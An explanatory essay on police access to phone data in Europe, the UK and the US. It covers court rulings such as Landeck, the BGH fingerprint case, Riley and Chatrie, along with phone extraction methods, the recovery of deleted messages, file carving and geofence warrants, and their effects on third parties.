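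Workload could also weaken the review. Soon after Landeck, the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the ruling's exact meaning would have to become clear in legal practice. Judges have since received many more requests, often urgent ones. Ouwerkerk and Crijns cite a parliamentary document according to which both prosecutors and judges have been using standard blocks of text. They consider this understandable but hard to reconcile with a decision on the individual case. A judge who signs a standard authorisation is unlikely to have considered what a particular search would reveal about the suspect's friends.

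It is also unclear how far an authorisation extends once police have the data. Suppose messages on the stolen-goods phone suggest that a contact is a drug dealer. Ouwerkerk and Crijns reject the idea that granting access once grants it for every purpose, but they see no clear basis in EU law for a new review each time. They propose requiring a new review at least when police want to use the data against a different suspect, and above all for a different offence. That would give a contact some protection when police start to treat them as a suspect.

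### Germany: a finger on the sensor

German law has long required a judge's approval for most house searches, and the courts have concluded that this approval is usually enough for phones too. The leading case concerned a former nursery worker who was banned for life from working with children after a conviction for making and possessing child abuse images. He found babysitting jobs through online portals and worked for eight families. A judge in Cologne issued a warrant to search his home for items including phones, because he had arranged the work online. Officers found two phones. When he refused to unlock them, the officers forced his right index finger onto the fingerprint sensors, and later found abuse images on both.

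Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2025) upheld the search on 13 March 2025. It based the unlocking on a provision that lets police take a suspect's fingerprints and carry out "similar measures", together with the general rules on seizure. It accepted that the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) applied and that access to a phone required prior review by a court. The court held that the house-search warrant met that requirement because it was issued partly to find phones, and that the warrant did not have to mention the fingerprint.

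Under this ruling, a warrant must show why the judge expects evidence on a phone and why the offence justifies access to private communications. But it need not list the apps, dates or contacts that officers may read. The BGH does require officers searching the data to avoid irrelevant confidential information as far as is reasonable. The protection of third parties therefore depends largely on the people doing the search, although Landeck gave the reviewer the power to restrict access.

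The ruling has many critics. Momsen and Süttmann (2026), in *Biometric device locks*, object that the court assessed the unlocking separately from the reading of the data. They see unlocking as a prelude to the search, like breaking down a door to search a flat, so they think one legal basis should cover both steps and reflect how intrusive the whole operation is. They argue that a rule on fingerprints does not do this, and that forced unlocking is inadmissible until parliament passes a law that does. They suggest the rules on secret online searches, which apply only to listed serious crimes, as a possible model.

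The BGH did apply the directive and the duty of prior review to the unlocking, which weakens the objection to separating the steps. The Higher Regional Court in Bremen, which Momsen and Süttmann also criticise, did not recognise that the directive applied. The criticism of the legal basis is more persuasive. The Court of Justice left it to "the national legislature" to define the factors for access, in particular the categories of offences, but the BGH accepted general seizure powers limited by the purpose of the investigation, proportionality and court decisions. This makes the Court of Justice's first condition very easy to meet. The BGH added that it would have admitted the images even if the forced unlocking had lacked a legal basis.

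Another German case shows what can happen when nobody limits what police read on a phone. In September 2023 the journalist Hendrik Torner watched police deal with three people after a climate demonstration in Bamberg. He recorded a voice memo that included officers speaking in public, and sent it to himself on the messaging app Signal. Police suspected him of unlawfully recording speech and seized his phone. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-liberties group that supports him, describes the case in *Police search confiscated cell phones*.

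According to an earlier appeal by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, officers took all 87 messages from the chat in which Torner kept notes to himself, and transcribed all nine voice notes. They then sampled the rest of the phone and wrote a second report, on his politics. It covered pictures, chats, group memberships and newsletters, and included contact email addresses. The officer explained that a detailed evaluation would have taken several weeks, so lack of time limited what the police read about Torner's acquaintances more than any court order did.

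In June 2025 the regional court in Bamberg ruled that the seizure was lawful only for the first three months. Later measures, including the analysis of the phone's contents, were unlawful because nobody had filed the criminal complaint that the offence required. That ground would not help suspects in most other cases. Torner has since taken the case to the Constitutional Court, arguing that the seizure rules don't limit how much data police may read and that a judge should set the type and extent of the analysis in advance. This is the campaigners' account of their own case, but the regional court's ruling supports their central claim that police searched the phone unlawfully.

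Many German lawyers want a similar reform. In 2024, a majority at the German Jurists' Conference, a large meeting on law reform, wanted court orders to specify the data police may inspect, according to eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Police Access to Mobile Phone Data*.

### Austria and France

Austria already has such a rule. In December 2023, ten months before the Landeck ruling, its Constitutional Court struck down the old provisions on seizing phones because they did not require a judge's prior approval. Under the replacement, in force since 1 January 2025, a prosecutor needs court approval to seize a device for its data. The order must state the categories of data, the content and the period that the police may examine. The law also separates the technical preparation of the data from its evaluation, so that investigators should receive only what the order covers.

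This protects third parties better than the German approach, because someone outside the investigation decides in advance which parts of the phone matter. The protection still depends on how narrowly prosecutors write their orders. An order for "all communications from the past five years" also names a category and a period, but it would cover most of the people on the invented phone.

France's highest court for criminal cases, the Court of Cassation, has accepted that a prosecutor cannot authorise access to the connection data that phone companies hold. According to a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, such access needs prior approval from a court or an independent administrative authority, and French law did not provide for this. The Court of Cassation was following a 2021 Court of Justice ruling that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent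 enough to review it. By the same reasoning, a French prosecutor's approval should not be enough to open a phone, which can reveal far more than a list of calls.

### Warrants in the United States

The US Supreme Court adopted a similar rule ten years before Landeck, in *Riley v. California* (2014). Police had stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags and arrested him after finding guns in the car. They searched his smartphone without a warrant and found material linking him to a gang and an earlier shooting. Officers may normally search what an arrested person is carrying, but the Court held unanimously that this power does not extend to the data on a phone, because a phone, unlike a wallet, can hold years of someone's private life. Police generally need a warrant to search that data, except in an emergency.

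A US judge asks whether there is probable cause to believe that the phone contains evidence of a crime. The judge does not also have to weigh whether the crime is serious enough to justify the intrusion, which EU law requires under Landeck. However, the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe specifically what officers may search and seize, whereas Landeck provides only for a power to restrict access.

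Courts differ on how much this particularity requirement limits a phone search. In *United States v. Bishop* (2018), a federal appeals court accepted a warrant that let police look at every file, because they could not know where on the phone the evidence would be. In *Burns v. United States* (2020), the District of Columbia's highest court rejected warrants for everything on two phones, because the police had shown reason to look for only a few kinds of data. In *People v. Hughes* (2020), Michigan's Supreme Court held that a warrant for evidence of drug dealing did not let police later search the same data for evidence of a robbery. Ouwerkerk and Crijns propose a similar limit for the Netherlands.

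A narrow warrant also protects a suspect's friends, but usually only the suspect can enforce its limits, and a suspect who pleads guilty may never do so.

### Should police open phones only for serious crimes?

The Austrian court that referred CG's case suspected that a minor drug offence could not justify full access to a phone. Earlier Court of Justice rulings supported this view, since they allow police to obtain detailed traffic and location data from phone companies only to fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security. A phone may hold the same data, along with photographs and the text of messages.

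The Court refused to extend that limit to phones. It reasoned that the LED covers criminal offences in general, that phone data can be very important to an investigation, and that limiting access to serious crimes would increase the risk of offenders going unpunished. The earlier rulings rested on a different directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications services and did not apply here because the police had gone straight to the phone. The odd result is that police investigating a minor offence may be unable to get a month of someone's location records from the phone company, yet could be allowed to read a similar history on the phone itself.

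There are good practical arguments for the Court's position. Threats, stalking and small frauds often take place on a phone, and the messages may be the only evidence. A rule that protected the sender's phone because the maximum sentence was low would do little for a victim of repeated threats. The line between serious and minor offences is also crude. Austrian law draws it at a maximum sentence of more than three years, which is a poor measure of the harm in a particular case. The German Jurists' Conference likewise rejected a general ban on seizing devices for minor offences, although it wanted more precise orders.

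The argument for limiting phone searches to serious crimes rests on how much a search harms people who have not been convicted. The BVerfG observed in the traffic-stop case that losing a phone and having police go through it can amount to a punishment in practice, when there is only an initial suspicion. The Torner case began with a voice memo and ended with a police report on his political life. A serious-crime rule would have prevented that search without relying on a busy judge to write a careful order. An automatic rule is especially valuable for the phone owner's contacts, who did nothing to cause the search.

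A fixed threshold for the seriousness of the offence seems too blunt to be the only safeguard. In a murder case, it would let police open the phone without protecting the hundreds of uninvolved people whose data is on it. Limits on which period, apps and contacts police can search help in both serious and minor cases. Member states can combine a threshold with these limits, because the directive lets them set higher safeguards than its own. For example, they could allow only narrow searches for minor offences and reserve access to a whole phone for serious ones.

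### Phones that victims and witnesses hand over

A phone's owner may also agree to a search. Victims and witnesses often do, because they want the police to solve the case or fear that it will collapse if they refuse. Their phones hold as much data about other people as a suspect's phone does.

In the United Kingdom, police requests to search the phones of people who reported rape became a public controversy. From 2019, police in England and Wales used a standard consent form warning complainants that the case might not go ahead if they refused. They withdrew it in 2020 after a legal challenge. In June that year the Information Commissioner, the UK's data-protection regulator, published an investigation into phone extraction by these forces. It found that practice varied between them, and that police often extracted and kept excessive amounts of data without an appropriate legal basis. The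 Commissioner doubted that consent could provide that basis. A person who has just reported a rape may not feel free to refuse, and cannot consent on behalf of the friends and relatives whose messages are on the phone.

In the same month, the Court of Appeal held in *Bater-James* that police should not routinely ask for a complainant's phone. They need a reasonable line of inquiry, and should consider whether they can view part of the phone or get the information elsewhere instead of copying everything.

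Parliament then replaced the informal practice with a statutory power, in sections 37 to 44 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022. The owner must hand over the phone voluntarily and agree to the extraction. Police may not put undue pressure on the owner. They must give written notice of what they are looking for, why, and what they will do with it. They must also make clear that a refusal will not by itself end the investigation. Special rules apply to children and to adults who cannot decide for themselves.

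The officer must also reasonably believe that the phone holds information relevant to a reasonable line of inquiry, and be satisfied that extracting it is necessary and proportionate. If there is a risk of obtaining other information as well, as there nearly always is, the officer must consider whether the police could get what they need another way. The officer may go ahead only if there is no alternative or if the alternative is not reasonably practicable. If a victim has received five threatening messages, for example, screenshots might be enough. This test protects third parties better than the owner's agreement can, because the police need a separate reason for taking the data even when the owner agrees.

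The Act does not require a judge's approval, and police in England and Wales do not usually need it to examine a phone they have lawfully seized from a suspect. An officer with a heavy caseload therefore decides whether a search is proportionate for people who do not know it is happening.

Consent is also a doubtful legal basis under EU law. Recital 35 of the LED states that people have no genuine choice when an authority orders them to comply. Recital 37 adds that consent should not in itself be a legal ground for police to process sensitive data. Even valid consent covers only the person who gives it. If a victim's sister has written to her about an illness, the victim can show the police her own messages, but she cannot waive her sister's rights in the messages her sister sent.

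Landeck does not settle whether police need prior review when the owner willingly unlocks the phone, because CG had refused. The owner's agreement makes the search less intrusive for the owner but not for the sister, so the Court's reason for requiring review still applies to her. However, requiring a judge's approval to search every victim's phone would be slow and could discourage people from reporting crimes. A sensible compromise would let victims show officers particular messages without prior review, but require review before police copy the whole phone.

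## Copying a device and recovering deleted data

A judge may approve only three months of messages from two apps, but the technician carrying out the order often has to copy far more. How much more depends on the phone, its software and the copying method. The copy may also contain messages and pictures the owner can no longer see, because deleting something on a phone often hides it without destroying it.

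### Three ways to copy a phone

In a logical extraction, the lightest method, the technician's software requests data through channels the phone's operating system already offers, such as its backup function. This usually produces contacts, call lists, photographs and the messages of some apps. It misses many apps' private folders and most deleted data.

A file-system extraction copies every file and folder, including those the owner cannot open. It includes apps' databases, logs and temporary files. To do this, the software normally needs administrator rights, which phone makers withhold even from the owner. A physical extraction copies the whole memory bit by bit, including areas where the system no longer lists any file.

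Sanna, Alcaraz and colleagues (2026) report in *MoLIFE*, which proposes a new way to examine phones, that examiners now rarely make physical copies of them. Recent phones encrypt their storage, so a physical copy is unreadable without the keys. Many phones also use a separate key for each file and discard it when the owner deletes the file. For most recent phones, a full file-system copy is therefore the most complete copy that police can use.

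On the invented phone from the stolen-goods case, the three methods would take in roughly the following.

| Method | What it copies | Other people's data |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Whatever the system exports | The 400 contacts, the photographs and some of the 60,000 messages |
| File system | All current files, including app databases | Also the remaining messages, the 150 group members whose numbers the owner never saved, and deleted records inside databases |
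| Physical | Every bit of storage | Also the remains of deleted files, if police can decrypt them |

*Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) points out that a loss of privacy on one phone also affects the owner's friends, family and peers. The usual list of targets for extraction software, maintained by the US standards body NIST, doesn't reflect this. It puts the address book under "personal information management", which suggests that the entries concern only the owner.

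Commercial tools try the least forceful ways of getting administrator rights first. Sanna and colleagues describe how the tools try existing trusted connections and backups, then load a temporary helper program, then exploit security flaws that the supplier keeps secret. As a last resort, the tools read the memory chip directly. The more forceful methods can alter timestamps or even make the phone wipe itself.

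European police buy a lot of this software. *EU and UK spent millions on Israeli phone cracking tech despite risks* (2026), by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, maps more than 150 public contracts with the Israeli supplier Cellebrite since 2023, worth €69 million in total. The United Kingdom is the largest buyer. Statewatch's *UK police using Israeli tools to scrape devices of pro-Palestine activists* (2026) puts British contracts at £25 million for 2023 to 2026. London's Metropolitan Police alone signed a three-year contract for £7.9 million, more than the £6 million total Statewatch found for France.

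These totals are probably too low. Greater Manchester Police's £3.4 million contract was missing from the government's contract tracker, and Statewatch identified it only after a defendant came forward. Cellebrite also has competitors such as Oxygen Forensics, which supplied US agencies and Russia's FSB security service and worked with EU law enforcement, according to a Politico investigation cited in The Insider's *Oxygen Forensics, which supplied software to U.S. government agencies and Russia’s FSB* (2026). Contract values also cannot show how many phones police copied, or for which offences.

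### Why deleted data survives

Most phone apps keep their records in SQLite, a compact database format that can hold all of an app's messages in one file. By default, SQLite leaves deleted messages in place until new records overwrite them. Encrypting each file separately does not prevent this, because the database file and its key still exist after a message is deleted. *AutoDFBench 1.0* (Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for forensic tools, lists a database's unused areas and change logs as places where deleted records can persist.

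One such log is the write-ahead log, a separate file where the app writes each change before merging it into the main database. Until the merge, the main file still contains the old version, so a message the user has just deleted may still be intact there. *Systematic Evaluation of Forensic Data Acquisition using Smartphone Local Backup* (2024) compared files on an iPhone with their backup copies. The only files altered during the backup were SQLite databases, and the study traced the differences to the write-ahead log. A backup may therefore not preserve a database exactly as it was on the phone.

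App developers can make much deleted data unrecoverable. *Forensic Analysis of the ChatSecure Instant Messaging Application on Android Smartphones* (2016) describes an app that overwrote records as it deleted them. The researchers deleted messages and files and could not recover them with specialised tools, including Cellebrite's.

WhatsApp was less thorough at the time. In *Forensic Analysis of WhatsApp Messenger on Android Smartphones* (2015), researchers recovered contacts that the user had deleted. If the database had already cleaned out the old rows, their method was to list everyone the app's logs showed the user adding, then remove everyone still in the contact list. The remaining people were the deleted contacts, although the logs did not show when the user had deleted them.

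The apps have changed since, but the second method shows how recovery can turn into reconstruction. No record shows that the owner removed a particular person, so the removal must be inferred. An investigator might also misread the reason for it, suspecting an attempt to hide an accomplice when the owner had only fallen out with a cousin.

The operating system also makes copies of an app's data that the app does not control. In a trial over a July 2025 attack on an immigration detention centre in Texas, the FBI presented Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone, although the app was no longer on the phone. The phone had saved the text of incoming messages in its notification database, according to 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect’s Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database*. SlashGear's *How The FBI Found Deleted Signal Messages From An iPhone* adds that the senders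 had set the messages to disappear and the timers had run out. The database held only incoming messages, so other people had written everything the FBI recovered from it.

Apple treated this as a security flaw. Its *About the security content of iOS 26.4.2 and iPadOS 26.4.2* (22 April 2026) acknowledges that a phone could keep notifications marked for deletion. The update also erases notifications the phone had already saved, according to 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages*. It cannot erase them from copies police made earlier.

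*Investigation and Automating Extraction of Thumbnails Produced by Image viewers* (2017) reports that, in an earlier study of Apple's desktop system, each image a user browsed created two database rows, one for the small preview and one with the original's name, size and folder. The earlier study did not test whether the rows outlasted the original. Deleted data may also survive in a backup made before the deletion, on a computer or in the cloud. The other person in a conversation also has a copy, and a disappearing-message timer cannot remove a screenshot of it.

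### Carving files out of raw storage

When the list that records where each file begins and ends is gone, software can search the raw storage for recognisable contents, a technique called file carving. Encryption has made file carving less useful on recent phones, but police still use it on computers, memory cards and older devices.

A simple carver finds the byte patterns that mark the start and end of a certain type of file and copies everything between them. This works if the file is in one piece. If it isn't, the carver also copies whatever lies between the pieces, which may be part of another file. In a study of 220 Windows laptops, nearly half of the fragmented files had their pieces out of order, according to *Scalpel3*, a paper presenting a new carving program (Waguespack, Goodwin and colleagues, 2026).

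Trying every combination is impractical, since even ten pieces known to belong together can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders. Carvers therefore use the rules of each file format to discard impossible combinations early. PNG images contain checksums, short control values that usually reveal a wrong join. For JPEG photographs, some methods instead compare the edges of the pieces and favour joins where the picture seems to continue.

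A machine-learning classifier reads the bytes of a fragment and estimates what kind of file it came from, so the carver can try likely photograph fragments before fragments of text or video. But Waguespack and colleagues observe that researchers usually test classifiers in isolation, on shuffled blocks with known labels. High accuracy on such a test is weak evidence that a carver can recover whole files. If a classifier is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will correctly label all ten pieces of a photograph only about 60% of the time. Even then, it has not determined whether the pieces belong to the same photograph.

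The new program was accurate in the researchers' own tests on more than 80,000 files, including files with gaps and pieces out of order. The researchers generated these disk layouts artificially, so the program could do worse on a damaged card from a real case.

Carving software can wrongly join fragments of different photographs, which can harm people who have nothing to do with a case. For example, two photographs from the same party have similar colours and light, so a carver could join the top of one to the bottom of the other. The result may show a guest next to a suspect they never met. Some methods replace a missing file header with settings from related pictures on the same device. Others match a fragment to a camera by its sensor's faint noise pattern, which can suggest which camera took the picture but not who was holding it.

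A tool can make such errors and still pass a test. The benchmark by Wickramasekara and colleagues counts a carved image as recovered if it opens and at least 20% of its bytes match the original. They chose that threshold because all the images they judged usable had exceeded it. The threshold is reasonable for measuring whether a tool found something, but far too low for deciding who is in a picture. They also ran two programs on Windows settings files, and the programs agreed on almost nothing in one deliberately manipulated set. Important recovered items therefore need checking with a second tool.

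Software can also attribute data recovered from a database to the wrong person. Suppose a recovered message lists its sender only as contact number 58. If the owner deleted that contact and the app later gave the number to somebody else, software that matches the message to the current contact list will name the wrong person. NIST's tests check whether a tool reports the source file of each element it recovers. Police reports should include the source file and mark the item as recovered. The LED's rules on accuracy and on separating facts from assessments support both practices.

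### Lena's messages in another activist's case

In 2025, Greater Manchester Police raided the home of a woman whom press reports call Lena. They questioned her on suspicion of involvement in direct action over the war in Gaza, and seized her devices. Six months later they told her they would take no further action.

Messages from her phone later appeared in the evidence file of another activist, called Nara. Statewatch has seen the document, an "Extraction Report" with Cellebrite's logo. It contained a full transcript of Signal messages, including some that the app's disappearing-messages function had deleted long before. *Revealed*, an article for the news site Zeteo UK (Kishtwari, 2026), reports that the conversations were between Lena and Nara's co-defendant. Nara faces four charges of conspiracy to commit criminal damage and is awaiting trial.

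The messages could have come from any of several remnants. Saved notifications would normally provide only the incoming half of a conversation, so a full transcript suggests that the software also found something else, such as database remnants or a copy on a linked computer. Police may also have copied some messages before their timers ran out, and those copies stay in the police file because the timers don't affect them.

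Nara told Kishtwari that police used the messages to find out about the co-defendant, then used what they found to gather more information about Nara. No court has tested Nara's account. If it is correct, a third party on Lena's phone became a suspect partly because of messages that both people had reason to think were gone. English police usually don't need a judge's approval to examine a suspect's phone, so nobody outside the force had to consider whether restoring the messages was proportionate.

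### The case for copying everything

Investigators have good reasons to copy a whole phone. A complete copy lets both sides check the evidence. The technician calculates a hash, a short value that changes if anything in the copy changes, and anyone can recalculate it later to confirm that the copy is unaltered. A complete copy also preserves material that may clear the accused, such as a seller's message promising that the watches in the stolen-goods case were genuine and paid for.

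Police also have reason to copy an unlocked phone quickly, because they may soon lose access to its data. The phone may restart and lock its encryption keys, somebody may wipe it remotely, or an update may close the security flaw that the tool depends on. Copying the phone at once lets police return it sooner as well.

The argument from integrity is weaker than it looks, because police often need more forceful methods to get a fuller copy, and a hash proves only that the copy has stayed the same since the technician made it. Sanna and colleagues regard methods that don't use administrator rights as safer for evidence, though incomplete. In the case of Hendrik Torner, the German journalist whose phone police seized over a voice memo, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders examined the phone after its return. His lawyers cite that examination to argue that the extraction left settings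 changed. They say that if malware later attacked such a phone, its traces could be hard or impossible to tell from those of the police software.

Torner's case also shows how a full copy lets police look beyond the evidence they are seeking. The officers were looking for one recording, and they knew its date and roughly what it contained. The entries in Torner's chat with himself were dated, so the officers could have filtered out those from other days. According to the appeal by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the police instead added seven extraction reports to the file. An officer concluded that Torner clearly belonged to Bamberg's "left scene" and disliked the police. Torner first learned how much they had examined when he got access to the case file in April 2024, more than six months after the seizure.

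In Statewatch's *From elite IDF units to European police* (2026), Davy Wang, a lawyer with the group supporting Torner, said that the police "should've looked for a single message". Wang called the result a political profiling report unrelated to the alleged offence. The Constitutional Court had not yet decided Torner's complaint in early December 2026.

### Selective extraction

Selective extraction means taking only the data needed for a case. A technician can select data on the phone itself, by copying only certain types or by photographing a conversation on the screen. Alternatively, a technical unit can copy everything, filter the copy by date, app or contact, and give investigators only the filtered data.

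Selecting data on the phone before copying it protects third parties best, because police never hold the rest, but this often fails for technical reasons. An app may keep all its conversations in one database file, so a tool that copies whole files cannot take one chat without the others. Extracting individual records requires software that can read the app's format, which may change with any update. Deleted records are even harder to filter, because they may have lost their date or sender.

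The lighter methods gave uneven results in the research that Sanna and colleagues review. In tests on Android phones without administrator rights, commercial tools were useful for contacts, messages, pictures and some app data, but ineffective for protected or deleted content. A tool for examining iPhone backups missed the data of many third-party apps. Other researchers could often retrieve records from particular apps, such as shared locations, by logical extraction or from a backup. These studies mainly measure how much evidence a method misses, so they are little help to a judge who wants to know how many messages from people unconnected to the case it leaves uncopied.

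The alternative proposed by Sanna and colleagues would not help third parties either, because it duplicates the whole phone, including everything other people sent to its owner. They suggest synchronising the phone with a "digital twin", an emulated copy on which examiners can use administrator rights without altering the original. This requires the owner's cooperation and would help protect the integrity of the evidence.

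For many phones, the realistic choice is therefore to copy first and filter afterwards. The BVerfG suggested a version of this for the filmed traffic stop, and Austria's 2025 law takes a similar approach.

This approach still leaves a complete copy, which investigators may be tempted to return to. A police force can reduce the risk by having the technical unit seal the full copy and log every access, and by requiring a new decision before anyone opens more of it. The defence should be able to request a search of the sealed part in case it contains evidence that clears the accused. This costs more than handing detectives the whole phone, but in a case like Torner's, with one recording on a known date, it would save them time.

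### Are disappearing messages legally protected?

Someone who sets a timer on a message clearly doesn't want a lasting record, but the LED attaches no legal consequence to that choice. Its rules apply to recovered data as to any other personal data, and its extra protection for sensitive data depends on what a message is about. If the friend in the stolen-goods example had set a timer on the clinic messages, police could process them only where strictly necessary, because they concern health. A joke sent with a timer between the same two people would get no extra protection.

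The Landeck ruling lets a judge restrict a search, which could include excluding recovered data, although the ruling does not list deletion among its factors for access. German constitutional law recognises a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's own IT system, and Torner's lawyers argue that this right covers seized phones. The right protects the whole device, whether or not its owner has deleted anything, and mainly helps the person who uses the device as their own. A friend who sent a disappearing message to that device has to rely on more general privacy rights.

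In the United States, courts have generally treated deleted files as part of the device that a warrant covers. The Supreme Court held in *California v. Greenwood* (1988) that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in rubbish left out for collection, partly because anyone could rummage through it. Unlike that rubbish, a message deleted on a locked phone has not been exposed to anyone by its owner. This difference rarely matters in practice, because a valid warrant allows police to search private material.

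There is a strong argument against protecting all disappearing messages from recovery. A drug dealer could keep all evidence from the police by changing one setting, and a victim could lose proof of threats because the sender chose a short timer. Recovered messages can also clear a suspect.

But it doesn't follow that police should routinely restore deleted messages. Recovery brings back conversations that the owner and the other person can no longer read, which makes it harder for either to correct a misleading fragment. They also can't see the recovery happen. Austria's Constitutional Court reasoned in 2023 that seizing a phone is not a truly open measure, partly because the owner cannot see whether police restore deleted data.

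A workable rule would require police to list the recovery of deleted data as a separate item when they request access to a phone. They would have to explain why the visible data is not enough, and the judge could allow recovery for one conversation and refuse it for the rest of the phone. In a minor case, the judge could refuse it altogether. Police would have an obvious reason to ask for recovery if they found signs that a suspect deleted messages after learning of the investigation.

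## Demanding company records about everyone near a crime

When police have no suspect whose phone they can seize, they may ask a company who was near the crime. A reverse search like this starts from a place, a time or a search term and returns everyone who matches, whereas an ordinary request asks for the records of a specific person, account or number. Most of the people returned will be uninvolved, but police look at their data because they cannot yet tell who the offender is.

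US investigators use three main kinds:

- A geofence warrant draws a virtual boundary around a place and asks a company which devices were inside it during a set period.
- A tower dump asks a phone company for every phone that connected to the masts near a crime scene.
- A keyword warrant asks a search company who looked up a particular term, such as the address of a house that somebody later burgled.

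The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) puts the number of geofence requests to Google in 2019 at roughly 9,000. By 2021 they made up more than a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States. Police used them to investigate murders, but also stolen pickup trucks and smashed car windows.

### How Google found a bank robber

On 20 May 2019, an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Camera footage showed him apparently talking on a phone as he arrived, but police could not identify him. On 14 June, they obtained a warrant for data from Google's Location History, an optional service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. It could locate a phone to within 20 metres and sometimes identify the floor it was on.

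The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes the three steps that followed.

| Step | Area and period | What Google handed over | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 150 metres of the credit union, 4:20 to 5:20 pm | Locations without names | 19 |
| 2 | Anywhere, 3:50 to 5:50 pm | Further locations, still without names | 9 |
| 3 | No new locations | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

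One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whom police might never have investigated without the warrant. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards. According to evidence his lawyers later tried to exclude, police then found nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the bank teller and a gun that matched the robber's, and Chatrie confessed.

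The circle covered about seven hectares, including a church. The second step had no boundary, so police could see where nine people had been before and after. Three had travelled to or from places including homes, a school and a hospital. Leaving out names does little to protect such people, because a journey that ends at a private house may be enough to identify whoever lives there.

The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down" the list, without giving criteria. As Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a separate opinion, the officers first asked for the later data on all 19 accounts and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Google, not the magistrate, therefore kept ten people out of the second step and 16 out of the third.

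### Passers-by inside the circle

A phone's recorded position is an estimate with a margin of error. Midpage's *United States v. Chatrie*, a summary of the trial court's 2022 ruling, reports that the first step produced 210 location points, one with a margin of about 387 metres. The area within that margin was more than six times as large as the geofence. If the point lay at the edge of the geofence, the phone could have been about 537 metres from the credit union. Google aimed for the true position to fall within its margin only 68% of the time, so about a third of readings would be off by more than the margin.

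A driver on a nearby road could therefore appear in the results without having entered the geofence, and the robber's phone could be missing. Police could avoid some of these errors by discarding any reading whose margin of error is wider than the geofence, or by requiring several readings in a row.

Accurate data can also point to the wrong person. In January 2020 Google told Zachary McCoy, of Gainesville, Florida, that police wanted data from his account, and gave him seven days to object in court. He had been cycling with an exercise app running and had passed a burgled house three times within an hour. He could object only because Google had warned him. His parents paid for a lawyer, and the police withdrew the demand and cleared him.

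Police in Avondale, Arizona, arrested Jorge Molina for murder in December 2018, partly because Google's records placed a device signed in to his account near the killing. He spent six days in jail. Police released him after learning, among other things, that his mother's former boyfriend sometimes used his car. People lend phones and stay signed in on old ones, so the location of a signed-in device does not establish where the account's owner was.

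No one has published a count of how many crimes geofence warrants solve or how many innocent people they lead police to question. The Supreme Court noted some uncertainty about how often the technique works. The Chatrie case shows how valuable it can be for a serious crime with no other leads, but such cases are little help in deciding whether police should use it for a minor one, such as a broken car window.

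### The Supreme Court's ruling

The US government mainly argued that police had not needed a warrant. The Fourth Amendment restricts "searches", and under the third-party doctrine, people usually cannot claim privacy in information they have voluntarily given to a business. The Supreme Court had applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979.

The Court first refused to extend the third-party doctrine to phone locations in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of shop robberies had obtained a known suspect's phone mast records without a warrant. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search, because people carry their phones everywhere and have no real choice about creating the records. It did not decide whether getting records for shorter periods or tower dumps was also a search.

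On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that obtaining Chatrie's Location History was also a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. The sixth, Justice Neil Gorsuch, reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property, since Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. That approach suits Location History better than phone mast records, which customers do not control.

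The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can be private, and that a geofence lets police choose such a place and see who went there. She also rejected the idea that police can track someone for a short period before the Constitution applies. Police could pick their two hours from a record of everywhere the person had been, so the short period helped them more than it limited their power.

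The other dispute was about whether users had chosen to share their location. Only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on Location History, which the government took as proof that people could live without it. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and warned those with Android phones that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. She added that the prompt did not say how often Google would record their location. People also choose a service when they send an email or store a photograph online, and if that choice ended their privacy, almost nothing on a smartphone would be protected.

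Justice Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined most of his reasoning on the Fourth Amendment, while Justice Clarence Thomas joined only his argument that the Court should not have decided the question in this case. In Alito's view, Chatrie had exchanged his data for a service and accepted the risk that Google would pass it on. Police had asked whether he was near a public place and where he went shortly before and after, far less than the 127 days of records in *Carpenter*. Alito also asked why locations need a warrant when bank records, which can reveal visits to a clinic or donations to a church, do not.

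The majority has no complete answer to the question about bank records, but Alito's test would leave uninvolved people with much less protection. A reverse search collects a little data about each of many people. If courts considered only how long police followed each person, collecting an hour's data on 10,000 people might never count as a search. The majority's rule protects those people's phone locations, though police may still act without a warrant in emergencies.

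As with phone searches, usually only the defendant can enforce the rule. Alito observed that Chatrie could not rely on the privacy of other people at the church.

### Can any warrant be narrow enough?

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, to decide whether the warrant was valid, including whether each step had probable cause and was specific enough. Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps failed. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the appeals court to find the warrant too broad. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reports that the court had set the case for argument by 20 October.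 Even if Chatrie wins on this point, the evidence may remain admissible because the officers relied on a warrant in good faith.

Courts disagree most about the first step. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), a case about the robbery of a postal worker, the Fifth Circuit held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended authority that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. Google had to search all 592 million accounts with Location History, and police could not describe the person they were looking for. By that reasoning, a warrant for a smaller area would still be a general warrant. The ruling binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

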